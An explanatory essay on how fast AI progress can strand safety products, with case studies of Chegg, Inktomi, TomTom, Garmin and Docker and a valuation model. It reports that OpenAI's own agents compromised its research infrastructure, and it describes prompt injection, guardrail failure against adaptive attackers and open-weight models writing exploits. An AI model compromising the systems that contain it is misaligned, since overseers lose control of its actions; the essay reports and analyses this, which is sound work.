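# How fast shifts in AI capability could strand safety products and the strategies of AI labs

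## What it means for a safety tool or a lab's plan to be stranded

A product that makes artificial intelligence (AI) safer can lose its value because AI models change, even when the firm selling it has made no obvious mistake. For example, a company might sell a filter against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email so that a model reading the text follows them instead of its user's. The filter blocks incoming text that looks like a hidden command, and customers buy it because today's models are vulnerable to these attacks. A new model may tell its user's instructions apart from other text so reliably that nobody needs a filter, or its maker may include a filter at no extra charge. Attackers may also use the new model to write hidden commands that the old filter misses, so customers keep paying for protection they no longer get.

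The filter was worth buying during one capability regime, a period in which what AI models can do, what they cost and who has them stay similar enough for one tool or plan to keep working. A capability shift is a change in any of these that ends the period. Regimes differ from tool to tool, so a model release that makes a text filter useless may not affect the lock on a server room. A product, skill or plan is stranded when it loses most of its value before it has recouped the money or effort put into it. Suppose the filter cost $1 million to build. It is stranded if it had earned only $200,000 when the new model arrived, but if it had earned $5 million, it has just reached the end of its life.

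### Absorbed, no longer needed, no longer working

A product is absorbed when the model maker or platform starts doing its job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on how much of its own work the company has handed to its Claude models, gives a small example. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws before the changes go in. Anthropic also ran the reviewer over old changes and estimates that it would have flagged about one in three of the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. A firm that sells code-checking tools now has less to offer Anthropic, and has to account for Anthropic offering the same service to everyone else.

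A product is no longer needed once the problem it solves has gone away. Safety has few clear examples, because models seldom lose a weakness completely, but code quality comes close. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed. A service that cleaned up machine-written code would have had much less to fix by the end of that period.

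A product no longer works when the problem remains but the tool has stopped solving it. This is especially likely to happen to guardrails, which are software outside a model that checks its inputs, outputs or actions and blocks some of them. The prompt-injection filter is one example. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, proved that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every attacker who keeps adapting the prompts. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, concluded that developers need to keep searching for prompts that break their systems and deal with them before adversaries do. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker would take to find an opening, and using a stronger model can shorten that search a great deal.

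These cases differ in who bears the loss. If a product is absorbed or no longer needed, its investors and employees may be the only ones hurt. When chatbots took customers from the homework-help company Chegg, for example, students could still get answers. If a product no longer works, the people it protected are exposed and may not know it. Sales are a poor warning of this failure, because a filter can stop catching attacks unnoticed and keep its revenue until something goes wrong. An absorbed product, by contrast, loses customers quickly because they can see the free alternative.

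Absorption can still harm the public. The model maker's version may be worse than the product it replaces, and customers may accept it anyway because it costs nothing extra. Absorption also leaves the model maker checking its own model, which matters a good deal if the product was meant to provide an outside check.

### What ends a regime

The most obvious kind of shift is a stronger model. METR, a nonprofit that tests how much work AI systems can do on their own, measures a model's strength by its time horizon, the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which METR measures or estimates for each of over a hundred software tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about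 five hours. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, in early 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A product that relied on models failing at tasks that take an expert a full working day had very little warning.

Models also get cheaper. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which the research group Epoch AI estimated rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price of a token (the unit of text by which companies sell model use) fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. It found that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models, which leaves about 28% of the original price after two years, and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. Flagship prices showed no steady decline, because models that reason at length before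 answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't.

Although the best performance available at any time stays expensive, a given level of performance soon gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of reaching a given benchmark score instead of the price of a token, and found it dropping very fast even for frontier models. A safety product that is economical only because running a second model as a checker costs too much therefore won't stay economical for long.

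Another kind of shift is in who has the models. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and once someone has downloaded them, the developer can neither monitor their use nor withdraw them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag behind the best closed models at around three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI gave four months for the period from January 2026. For cyberattack skills, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. The lag isn't obviously shrinking, but it is short, and open-weight models have become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argued in August that almost nobody had used R1 for work of economic value, while the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM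 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone whose defence depends on such skills staying in closed models has to assume that open-weight models will have them within about half a year.

A new training method can end a regime even if no one builds a bigger model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that the preceding year's gains came increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including refining it for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. A rule that sorts models into risk classes by the size of their initial training run would miss much of that improvement.

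The remaining kind of shift is AI speeding up AI research, which matters mostly because it makes the other shifts happen sooner. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors. No company says it has reached that point. But in September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

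### How fast the shifts are coming

Anthropic's essay has the most detailed numbers from inside a company. The length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

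If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 11 over two years, compared with 64 if it doubles every four months. At the faster rate, a firm that needs two years to build a safety product and earn back the cost would end its plan under very different conditions from those at the start.

There are reasons to discount these numbers. Anthropic sells the models in question, and it concedes that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also cautions that the size of the 52-fold speedup depends on how much slack the starting program contained. Outside evidence is more modest but points the same way:

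- METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.
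- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) covers a pilot in which researchers worked on one fixed problem with one of two Claude models, chosen at random. Those using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. That is a single task, and one with an easily measured goal.
- OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives an estimate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The company's agents finished 46% of them without help in October, against 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

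AI capabilities improve unevenly, so a safety tool can stay useful for a long time despite fast average progress if it covers something models are still bad at. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six recent models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

Predictable shifts in AI capability would be easier to plan for, but even specialists can misjudge their timing. Alan LeFort, who runs the security vendor StrongestLayer, argues in Computer Weekly's *The decay problem developers need to address in AI security* that model releases are points on a predictable curve, not sudden steps. If so, a firm unprepared for a new model has planned badly. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January 2026 forecast that extended METR's time-horizon trend, with some allowance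 for recent acceleration. The median guess was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Cotra works on these measurements professionally and got the direction right but the date wrong, which is a serious error for an investment that has to pay for itself by a certain month.

### Who is exposed

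Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, cause capability shifts and are also hurt by them. Their income depends on customers paying for something better than what anyone can download. Anthropic has drawn up documents for a share offering, so outside shareholders may soon bear part of the risk that downloadable models catch up. Capability shifts can also make labs' safety measures fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company discovered its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down the service in which it was training them, restored it with much tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The arrangements that had apparently been enough for weaker agents failed with these. OpenAI also said it cannot assume that safety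 will progress as fast as capability.

Firms selling safety products have less control over what happens to them. Robust Intelligence is typical of the business. Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* reports that Yaron Singer and Kojin Oshiba founded it in 2019 to probe AI models for weaknesses and protect them against abuse, and that the networking company Cisco bought it in August 2024. Founders can pass the risk of being absorbed to a larger company by selling to it. Since that sale, the model makers have moved closer to this market. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic stood to profit from selling cyber-defence tools themselves.

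Independent testers face a different danger: models can outgrow their tests. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Such a test still produces a number, but it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. New tasks can fix this, but someone has to write them, and METR prefers to pay skilled people to attempt them for comparison. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

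Foundations, governments and the labs themselves are the main funders of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Researchers develop training methods, look for ways to inspect what happens inside a model, and build tests for deception and other unwanted behaviour.

Funders mostly pay for people's time, and some of that time is becoming less scarce. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs,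 or $22.50 an hour. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, which seriously limits its use, and humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. On this evidence, a grant for several years of work on a problem with a ready-made score looks at risk of being stranded, much more so than a grant for working out which problems to score and how.

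## How firms lost their core value when the technology beneath them changed

Safety products are too new to have much of a track record, but older technology firms have been through similar shifts. Chegg sold homework help, Inktomi sold software that saved internet providers bandwidth, TomTom and Garmin sold satellite navigation devices, and Docker sold tools for running software on servers. Each lost a market it had counted on when the technology around it changed. Their outcomes varied, and Garmin is now much bigger than before.

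### Chegg: answers that became free

Students paid Chegg up to $19.95 a month for answers to textbook and exam questions. Sherwood News' *ChatGPT scrambled the Chegg* describes a library of 46 million answers and more than 70,000 freelance experts in India who answered new questions, sometimes in under 15 minutes. Both were hard to copy as long as only people could solve the problems. Remote teaching during the pandemic made the service very popular, largely for cheating, and in February 2021 the company was worth $14 billion.

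ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could work through a new problem in seconds for free. Chegg noticed no effect at first, but student interest in ChatGPT jumped in March 2023, when OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4. On May 1, Chegg told investors that this interest was hurting new sign-ups. Prakash (2023), in *Chegg’s shares tumbled nearly 50% after the edtech company said its customers*, reported that the shares fell over 49% the next day.

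Revenue took much longer to fall, dropping 7% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. The table gives quarterly figures in millions of dollars. Figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Chegg's *Investor Relations Data Sheet* (2026), those for the first half of 2026 from the company's later results, and those for the latest quarter from EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). Academic Services is mainly the homework business, and Skilling is job training and language courses.

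| Quarter | Total revenue | Change on a year earlier | Academic Services | Skilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 174.4 | −7% | 154.0 | 20.4 |
| Q2 2024 | 163.1 | −11% | 144.3 | 18.9 |
| Q3 2024 | 136.6 | −13% | 117.8 | 18.8 |
| Q4 2024 | 143.5 | −24% | 127.5 | 16.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 121.4 | −30% | 105.3 | 16.1 |
| Q2 2025 | 105.1 | −36% | 87.9 | 17.2 |
| Q3 2025 | 77.7 | −43% | 60.2 | 17.6 |
| Q4 2025 | 72.7 | −49% | 54.9 | 17.7 |
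| Q1 2026 | 63.3 | −48% | 45.7 | 17.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 51.8 | −51% | 34.3 | 17.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 46.5 | −40% | 30.0 | 16.4 |

Chegg's Academic Services business lost four-fifths of its revenue in two and a half years. If the fourth quarter matches the company's forecast, Chegg's revenue for 2026 will be about $200 million, roughly a quarter of its $767 million in 2022.

The delay makes sense because existing subscribers mostly stayed, while fewer new students arrived to replace those who graduated. Google made this worse by showing AI-written answers above its search results, which cut the traffic that had brought students to Chegg's pages. Chegg praised its retention in 2023 and still called it "very strong" in August 2026, in the same release that reported a 51% fall in revenue (Chegg, 2026). Retention counts only people who have already chosen the product, so it gives little warning that a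 firm is being stranded, and new sign-ups were a far better signal.

Chegg also recognized the loss late in its accounts. It wrote off $677 million of assets in the second and third quarters of 2024, more than its revenue for that whole year. Its share price had fallen more than a year earlier.

Chegg responded to the threat before its share price collapsed, announcing CheggMate, a study assistant built on GPT-4, in April 2023. Dan Rosensweig, the chief executive, pointed out that Chegg had beaten free sites before. An analyst at Morgan Stanley thought CheggMate was highly unlikely to protect the company, and it didn't. That August Chegg turned to Scale AI, which supplies training data, for help building its own models, but Chegg's 46 million answers were not enough to close the gap with OpenAI.

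By early 2025 Chegg was considering a sale. It warned that the trends "will worsen before they get better" (Chegg, 2025). In October it decided to stay independent and cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff. Lutz (2025) reported in *Chegg’s CEO once said he’s the ‘poster child’ for AI shock* that Rosensweig, who had stepped down as CEO, returned to the role.

Chegg's plan since then has been to run the homework business for cash and put the money into training. In February Chegg (2026) forecast double-digit growth for the year in Skilling, its training business. Skilling revenue grew 9% in the first quarter and 2% in the second, then shrank 6% in the third. In August the company stopped giving a separate forecast for Skilling and widened its aim to helping students find internships and jobs. To make up for the decline in the homework business, Skilling would have had to replace the $331 million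 in annual revenue that Academic Services lost between 2023 and 2025, nearly five times what Skilling earned in 2025.

Cutting costs went better. Chegg (2026) reported in May that it had cut about 40% of its costs in six months, and by the end of September it had no convertible debt left. Barchart (2026) put Chegg's market value at about $89 million after the August results. Chegg held $38.5 million in cash net of debt at the end of June, so investors valued everything else it owned at around $50 million.

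AI did not cause all of Chegg's fall from $14 billion in 2021. Glancy Law's *Chegg, Inc*, a law firm's page about a shareholder lawsuit, records a 48.8% drop in the share price to $32.12 on November 2, 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Students had gone back to campus, and fewer were enrolling than Chegg had expected. The shares had fallen from about $63 to about $17 by just before the ChatGPT warning. Revenue is the fairer measure of AI's effect, since it was nearly flat in 2022.

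### Inktomi: saving a cost that collapsed

Inktomi grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, and sold a web cache called Traffic Server to internet providers, including America Online. In the late 1990s, providers paid heavily for the capacity to fetch pages from distant servers, and their customers kept requesting the same popular pages. Traffic Server stored copies of these pages nearby, so the provider had to fetch each one only once.

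The caching software was worth roughly the traffic it avoided multiplied by the price of carrying that traffic. William Norton, a specialist in how networks buy capacity from each other, estimated the US price at about $1,200 a month per megabit per second in 1998 and about $200 in 2002. A cache that avoided 100 megabits per second therefore saved a provider about $120,000 a month in 1998 and $20,000 in 2002. The software worked as well as before, but telecoms companies had laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and the price of capacity collapsed. Growing traffic made up for some of the loss, but a provider with cheap capacity could also buy more of it and avoid the trouble of running a cache.

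Inktomi's shares peaked at around $240 in March 2000. Its annual revenue roughly halved in the two years to September 2002, and that December Yahoo agreed to buy the company for $1.65 a share, about $235 million in total. The dot-com crash was also bankrupting many of Inktomi's customers in those years, so the damage from the crash can't be cleanly separated from the effect of cheap bandwidth.

Yahoo wanted Inktomi for its web search engine, which had looked less exciting than caching during the boom. Yahoo later released Traffic Server, Inktomi's caching software, as open source. Large networks kept using it, but it could no longer support a company worth billions.

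### TomTom and Garmin: a platform's free feature

Car navigation devices combined a satellite receiver, a digital map and software that planned routes and spoke directions. Good maps were scarce because someone had to drive the roads and keep the records current. TomTom valued them enough to pay €2.9 billion for the mapmaker Tele Atlas in 2008.

On October 28, 2009, Google announced free spoken navigation for Android phones. TomTom's shares fell about 21% that day and Garmin's about 16%. Google had been a customer of Tele Atlas, TomTom's mapping subsidiary, but had replaced Tele Atlas's US maps with its own that month. Google made its money from advertising and wanted people to buy Android phones, so it had no need to charge for directions. TomTom had seen that navigation was moving to phones and had launched an iPhone app that summer for about $100, but this did not protect it from a free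 competitor.

TomTom's sales, like Chegg's, fell long after its shares did. Its revenue was about €1.48 billion in 2009, rose slightly in 2010, and fell to about €960 million by 2013. Google's service started in the United States on a handful of new phones, and drivers had to own one before they could do without a separate device. Part of TomTom's decline had begun before Google's launch. The market was becoming saturated, the financial crisis had hit consumer spending, and TomTom had already written off more than €1 billion of the Tele Atlas purchase in its 2008 accounts.

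TomTom turned to selling maps and traffic data to carmakers and technology companies, including Apple, and remains a much smaller business. Garmin's revenue fell from about $3.5 billion in 2008 to $2.7 billion in 2010, then recovered to about $6.3 billion in 2024. The company had made equipment for boats and aircraft before it sold a car device, and it already had a line of running watches. Those products used much of the same engineering, and a free phone app wasn't a good substitute for any of them.

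### Docker: the standard settled elsewhere

Docker made it easy to put a program in a container, a package with everything the program needs to run the same way on any machine. It released the tool as free, open-source software in 2013, and developers adopted it quickly. A business with thousands of containers also needs software to decide which machine runs each one and to restart those that fail. Docker planned to make its money from its own version of this software, called Swarm.

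In 2014 Google released a rival, Kubernetes, which was also open source. A year later it handed Kubernetes to a neutral foundation, which made it safe for Google's competitors to support. By the end of 2017 Amazon and Microsoft had both announced Kubernetes services on their clouds, and Docker had agreed to support it alongside Swarm. In November 2019 Docker sold its enterprise business to the infrastructure company Mirantis, and about three-quarters of Docker's employees moved with it.

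After the sale, Docker was a small company with a tool that millions of developers used but few paid for. In 2021 it began charging larger businesses for Docker Desktop, the version that runs on a developer's own computer. The following year, investors valued the company at $2.1 billion, more than they had before the sale. Docker kept its users throughout, but it had planned to charge for a layer that the cloud companies could give away or bundle with their own services.

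### Three ways to lose a market

Inktomi's caching software was valuable because bandwidth was scarce, and that scarcity ended. The warning sign was the price of bandwidth, which anyone could have tracked but the company could not influence. A safety product is in the same position if its value comes from reducing another cost, such as the cost of human review. Its makers should watch that cost at least as closely as they watch competitors.

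Google gave navigation away because it made its money elsewhere, and OpenAI offered ChatGPT free while it built a business on subscriptions and sales to companies. A specialist can't win on price against a rival that doesn't need to make money from the product. Large companies threatened Docker in a different way, by agreeing to build on someone else's standard. Docker could have lost even with the better product, because customers wanted whatever all the cloud providers supported.

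Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned startups about the second of these on the podcast *20VC* in April 2024. He said startups could build on AI by assuming that models will stay about as good as they are and adding small fixes for their weaknesses, or by assuming that models will keep improving quickly. He thought nearly everyone should assume rapid improvement, but that many startups had not, and that OpenAI would "steamroll" them just by doing its normal work. The advice was self-interested, since startups that follow it assume OpenAI will succeed, but his forecast of model progress has held up well.

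But Altman's test is incomplete as business advice. CheggMate would have improved with every new GPT model, so Chegg passed the test, but it still lost most of its revenue. Its students could get the same improvements directly from OpenAI. A firm needs to expect better models and also own something the model maker lacks.

The failure that matters most for safety is a product that stops working while customers still rely on it. None of the four cases involves this failure, so the business record is a poor guide to it.

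### What the theories explain

Since the 1980s, management researchers have argued about why established firms fail when the technology they depend on changes. Three papers remain central to the debate, and they differ on what those firms lack.

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson's *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986) traces the problem to firms' skills. It followed the US airline, cement and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980, using a performance measure for each, such as the output of the largest cement kiln. Performance improved in small steps for long periods, with occasional sudden jumps. Some jumps were competence-enhancing, meaning that they built on what existing firms knew how to do, while others were competence-destroying, meaning that they made that knowledge obsolete. Existing firms usually introduced the competence-enhancing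 jumps, and the industry became more stable afterwards. Newcomers usually introduced the competence-destroying ones, after which more firms entered the industry relative to the number that left.

Chegg fits the theory well. It knew how to recruit experts, check their work and store the answers so that students could find them, and a newcomer made most of that knowledge unnecessary. Inktomi doesn't fit, because its engineers knew as much about caching in 2002 as in 1998, and the change was in a price in a neighbouring market. The theory doesn't cover firms whose skills stay intact while the need for them shrinks, which is what the term "no longer needed" describes.

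In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied seemingly minor innovations, distinguishing knowledge of a product's components from "architectural knowledge" of how they fit together. An innovation that rearranges the components can ruin the leading firm even if it barely changes any of them. Over time, a firm builds its assumptions about the arrangement into its departments, habits of communication and sense of which problems matter, so it struggles to notice when those assumptions no longer hold.

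Among companies making the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon chips, the leader changed with nearly every generation of equipment, even though the new machines used familiar parts. When Canon brought out a better design, engineers at the established firm Kasper examined it and dismissed it as a copy of their own. They had missed how differently the parts worked together.

Phone navigation was an architectural change in this sense. The receiver, map, route planner and screen remained, but they were now part of a device that people carried for other reasons, and the map arrived over the network. Docker's case looks similar, because containers stayed much the same while control moved to the software that coordinated them. TomTom and Docker both understood the new arrangement reasonably well. TomTom had a phone app before Google's announcement, and Docker built Swarm. But both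 were badly placed to profit from the change, so Henderson and Clark's explanation, that the firm fails to see it, doesn't hold for either.

David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) examines why inventors so often lose the profits to someone else. EMI, the British company that developed the CT scanner, led the market for a few years and then dropped out of the business, while competitors such as General Electric prospered. Teece argues that who profits depends on three factors. The first is how easily others can copy the invention, given patents, secrecy and the nature of the technology. The second is whether the industry has settled on a standard design. The third is who owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things needed to sell the invention, such as distribution, servicing, manufacturing or a related product. If copying is easy and the design has settled,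 the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to obtain.

This theory explains more of the four cases than the other two do. Docker's invention was open source, so anyone could use it, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft owned the data centres where containers ran. Google owned the phone operating system and the advertising business that paid for free directions, but Garmin survived because its engineering, brand and dealers were useful for watches and aircraft as well as cars. Chegg's answer library was worth little outside homework help, so it lost its value when the product did.

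Inktomi again fits poorly, because no other firm captured the profit it lost on caching, most of which disappeared. Teece's theory is also loose enough to look convincing in hindsight. Before 2023 a sensible analyst could have listed Chegg's brand, subscribers and 46 million checked answers as excellent complementary assets for an AI tutor, and Chegg's managers did more or less that. An investor can use the theory to ask which assets will stay scarce after the shift, but it provides no reliable way to know the answer beforehand.

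### Why chosen cases exaggerate the danger

All four cases were chosen because something went wrong, which is a serious weakness of the method. Suppose a technological change threatens 100 firms and 10 of them collapse. Someone who studies only those 10 will find a convincing mechanism in each and may conclude that such changes are usually fatal, even though 90 firms survived. An investor needs to know both how firms get stranded and how often, but cases like these can only show how.

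Sherwood News calls Chegg's fall "one of the more predictable outcomes in public markets", but it wrote that after the shares had lost 99% of their value, and hindsight can make a collapse look more predictable than it was. A fair test of predictability would list the firms that people in early 2023 expected AI to destroy and count how many have since lost most of their revenue.

Stack Overflow seemed especially exposed to language models, which are very good at answering the technical questions that programmers post on its website. The technology group Prosus bought the company for $1.8 billion in 2021. The number of new questions has since fallen by more than 90% from its peak, and in October 2023 the company cut 28% of its staff. Revenue nevertheless grew, to about $115 million in the financial year to March 2025. Stack Overflow sells companies a private version of the site for their own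 engineers' knowledge, and it licenses its archive of human answers to AI developers, including OpenAI and Google. Chegg also had a large archive and a well-known name, so having an archive didn't by itself determine how either company fared.

How far this counts as survival depends on whose investment is at stake. The company has outlasted many predictions that it would fail, but it was still losing money that year, and Prosus has written down the value of its investment. The archive may also lose value as it ages, because few people are adding to it. Prosus's purchase looks at least partly stranded, even though the company's revenue is higher than before.

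Garmin is the stronger counterexample. Investors worried about its car navigation devices cut its value by a sixth in one day. Sales of those devices did shrink, but the company's total revenue has more than doubled since. Docker also recovered, but anyone writing in late 2019 would have counted it as a failure, so the conclusion depends heavily on when one looks. In these recoveries, the original product usually did much worse than the company. A funder who backs one tool and has no claim on what the firm builds next therefore faces a risk closer to that of someone invested only in Garmin's car navigation devices than to that of Garmin's shareholders.

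## How to value an investment that may soon be obsolete

Cases like Chegg and Garmin show how firms get stranded, but anyone deciding whether to fund a safety tool also has to estimate the cost of that risk. A short formula gives a rough estimate. The dollar figures below are for a hypothetical tool and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The basic formula

Suppose a tool costs C to build and then earns a margin of b a year, meaning revenue minus running costs. Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, so the funder discounts it at a yearly rate r. The obsolescence rate, h, is the yearly rate at which the tool risks being stranded, and one divided by h is its expected life in years. Its net value is

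b/(r + h) − C

With no risk of obsolescence, a margin of b a year forever is worth b/r today, where r is the discount rate. The risk acts like a higher discount rate, because next year's margin is worth less if it may never arrive. The standard formula in the economics of innovation values an innovation as its yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which newer innovations displace it (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, *Lessons from Schumpeterian Growth Theory*, 2015).

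Suppose a tool costs $10 million to build (C) and yields $6 million a year (b) until it becomes obsolete, with a discount rate of 10% a year (r). If it never becomes obsolete (h = 0), its net present value is $50 million. If its expected life is two years (h = 0.5), it breaks even. If its expected life is one year (h = 1), it loses about $4.5 million.

An investment that breaks even on average can still be risky. The tool needs about 1.8 years of sales to pay back its cost with interest, and at h = 0.5 it has only a 40% chance of lasting that long. About 60% of such projects would therefore be stranded, and profits from the long-lived ones would cover the losses. A funder who can afford only one project will probably lose money on it.

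Development time lowers the value further. A delay of L years before the first sale multiplies b/(r + h) by e^(−(r + h)L), where e is about 2.718. With a six-month delay and h = 0.5, the factor is 0.74, and a project that would otherwise break even loses about $2.6 million. Most of the loss comes from the 22% chance that a shift arrives before the tool is on sale. The tool would need an expected life of about 2.7 years to break even despite the delay.

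### Choosing an obsolescence rate

The result depends heavily on h, which nobody can observe for a new tool. Evidence from older innovations suggests a low value. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises work by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the extra profits from innovation in postwar US business faded by about 20% a year. At h = 0.2, the example tool gains $10 million.

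AI models lose their position much faster. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked every model version sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly all the major developers. A leading version's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell 96% in a year, so a developer has only months to earn back the version's cost. A 96% fall in a year is a continuous rate of 3.2 a year, at which the example tool would lose about $8.2 million of its $10 million. The formula also works for gradual declines, because it gives the same value whether a margin shrinks steadily at rate h or stops suddenly with risk h. Chegg's homework revenue, for example, shrank at a rate of about 0.65 a year from early 2024.

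A rate of 3.2 is probably too pessimistic for most safety tools. OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, and even among them the rate varied by use. Leading versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks but none of their share of translation. Buyers leave quickly when they need the best available performance and have less reason to move when they don't. A filter that customers buy to stop the newest attacks is therefore likely to become obsolete sooner than software that records what an AI system did.

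Market growth also matters, because the basic formula holds b constant until the tool is stranded. The median leading version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less in dollars, since OpenRouter's revenue had grown about twelvefold. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the drop would have been 67% to 78% if the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue. A safety firm can lose share rapidly and still recover its costs, but only if its market is growing as fast as OpenRouter's did.

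### Adapting the product after each shift

So far, a shift has ended the tool's earnings for good. Suppose instead that after each shift the firm can try to adapt the tool at cost k, with probability p of success. Shifts arrive at rate h, so the firm spends hk on adaptation in an average year, and its margin falls from b to b − hk. Only a failed adaptation now ends the product, and failures arrive at the lower rate h(1 − p). With both changes, the net value becomes

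(b − hk)/(r + h(1 − p)) − C

At h = 1, with k = $2 million and p = 0.8, the yearly margin falls from $6 million to $4 million, but the expected life rises from one year to five. The tool gains about $3.3 million instead of losing $4.5 million. Without adaptation, it would need an expected life of nearly three years to be worth as much, so low-cost adaptation can matter more than how long the tool would last without it.

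The table gives the example tool's net value in millions of dollars. The last column assumes no development delay.

| Shifts per year (h) | Average wait for a shift | No adaptation | No adaptation, six months' delay | Adaptation at $2m, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no shifts | +50.0 | +47.1 | +50.0 |
| 0.25 | 4 years | +7.1 | +4.4 | +26.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 0.0 | −2.6 | +15.0 |
| 1 | 1 year | −4.5 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
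| 2 | 6 months | −7.1 | −9.0 | −6.0 |

Adaptation barely reduces the tool's losses if shifts come every six months, because the firm then spends $4 million of its $6 million margin on keeping up. With one shift a year, the project breaks even only if p is at least 0.7, and managers can easily overestimate p. The value of p also depends on the kind of stranding. Engineers can retrain a filter that has stopped catching attacks, but a better filter may not win back customers who now get one free. CheggMate, a quick adaptation to GPT-4, failed for much the same reason.

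Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* shows how design can lower k. The post is about harnesses, the software that lets a model act as an agent by passing its requests to tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at once, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness reset the text periodically. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, which made the resets useless. Anthropic then separated the harness from the record of past events and from the environment where Claude runs code, so that engineers can replace any of the three without rebuilding the others.

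Model developers already rely on adaptation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next versions, including data, methods and infrastructure, loses value at a rate of 0.5 to 0.7 a year, about a fifth of the rate for a single version. A safety firm could similarly expect its collection of past attacks, or its method for finding new ones, to outlast any particular filter. Its gain would depend on the share of its spending that goes into those reusable parts, a share that even AI developers don't disclose.

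### Paying to keep a choice open

The formula treats the decision as build now or never, but a funder can often wait or start small. Economists call the right to make an investment decision later a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. The right to decide later can be worth paying for, either in cash or by giving up early income.

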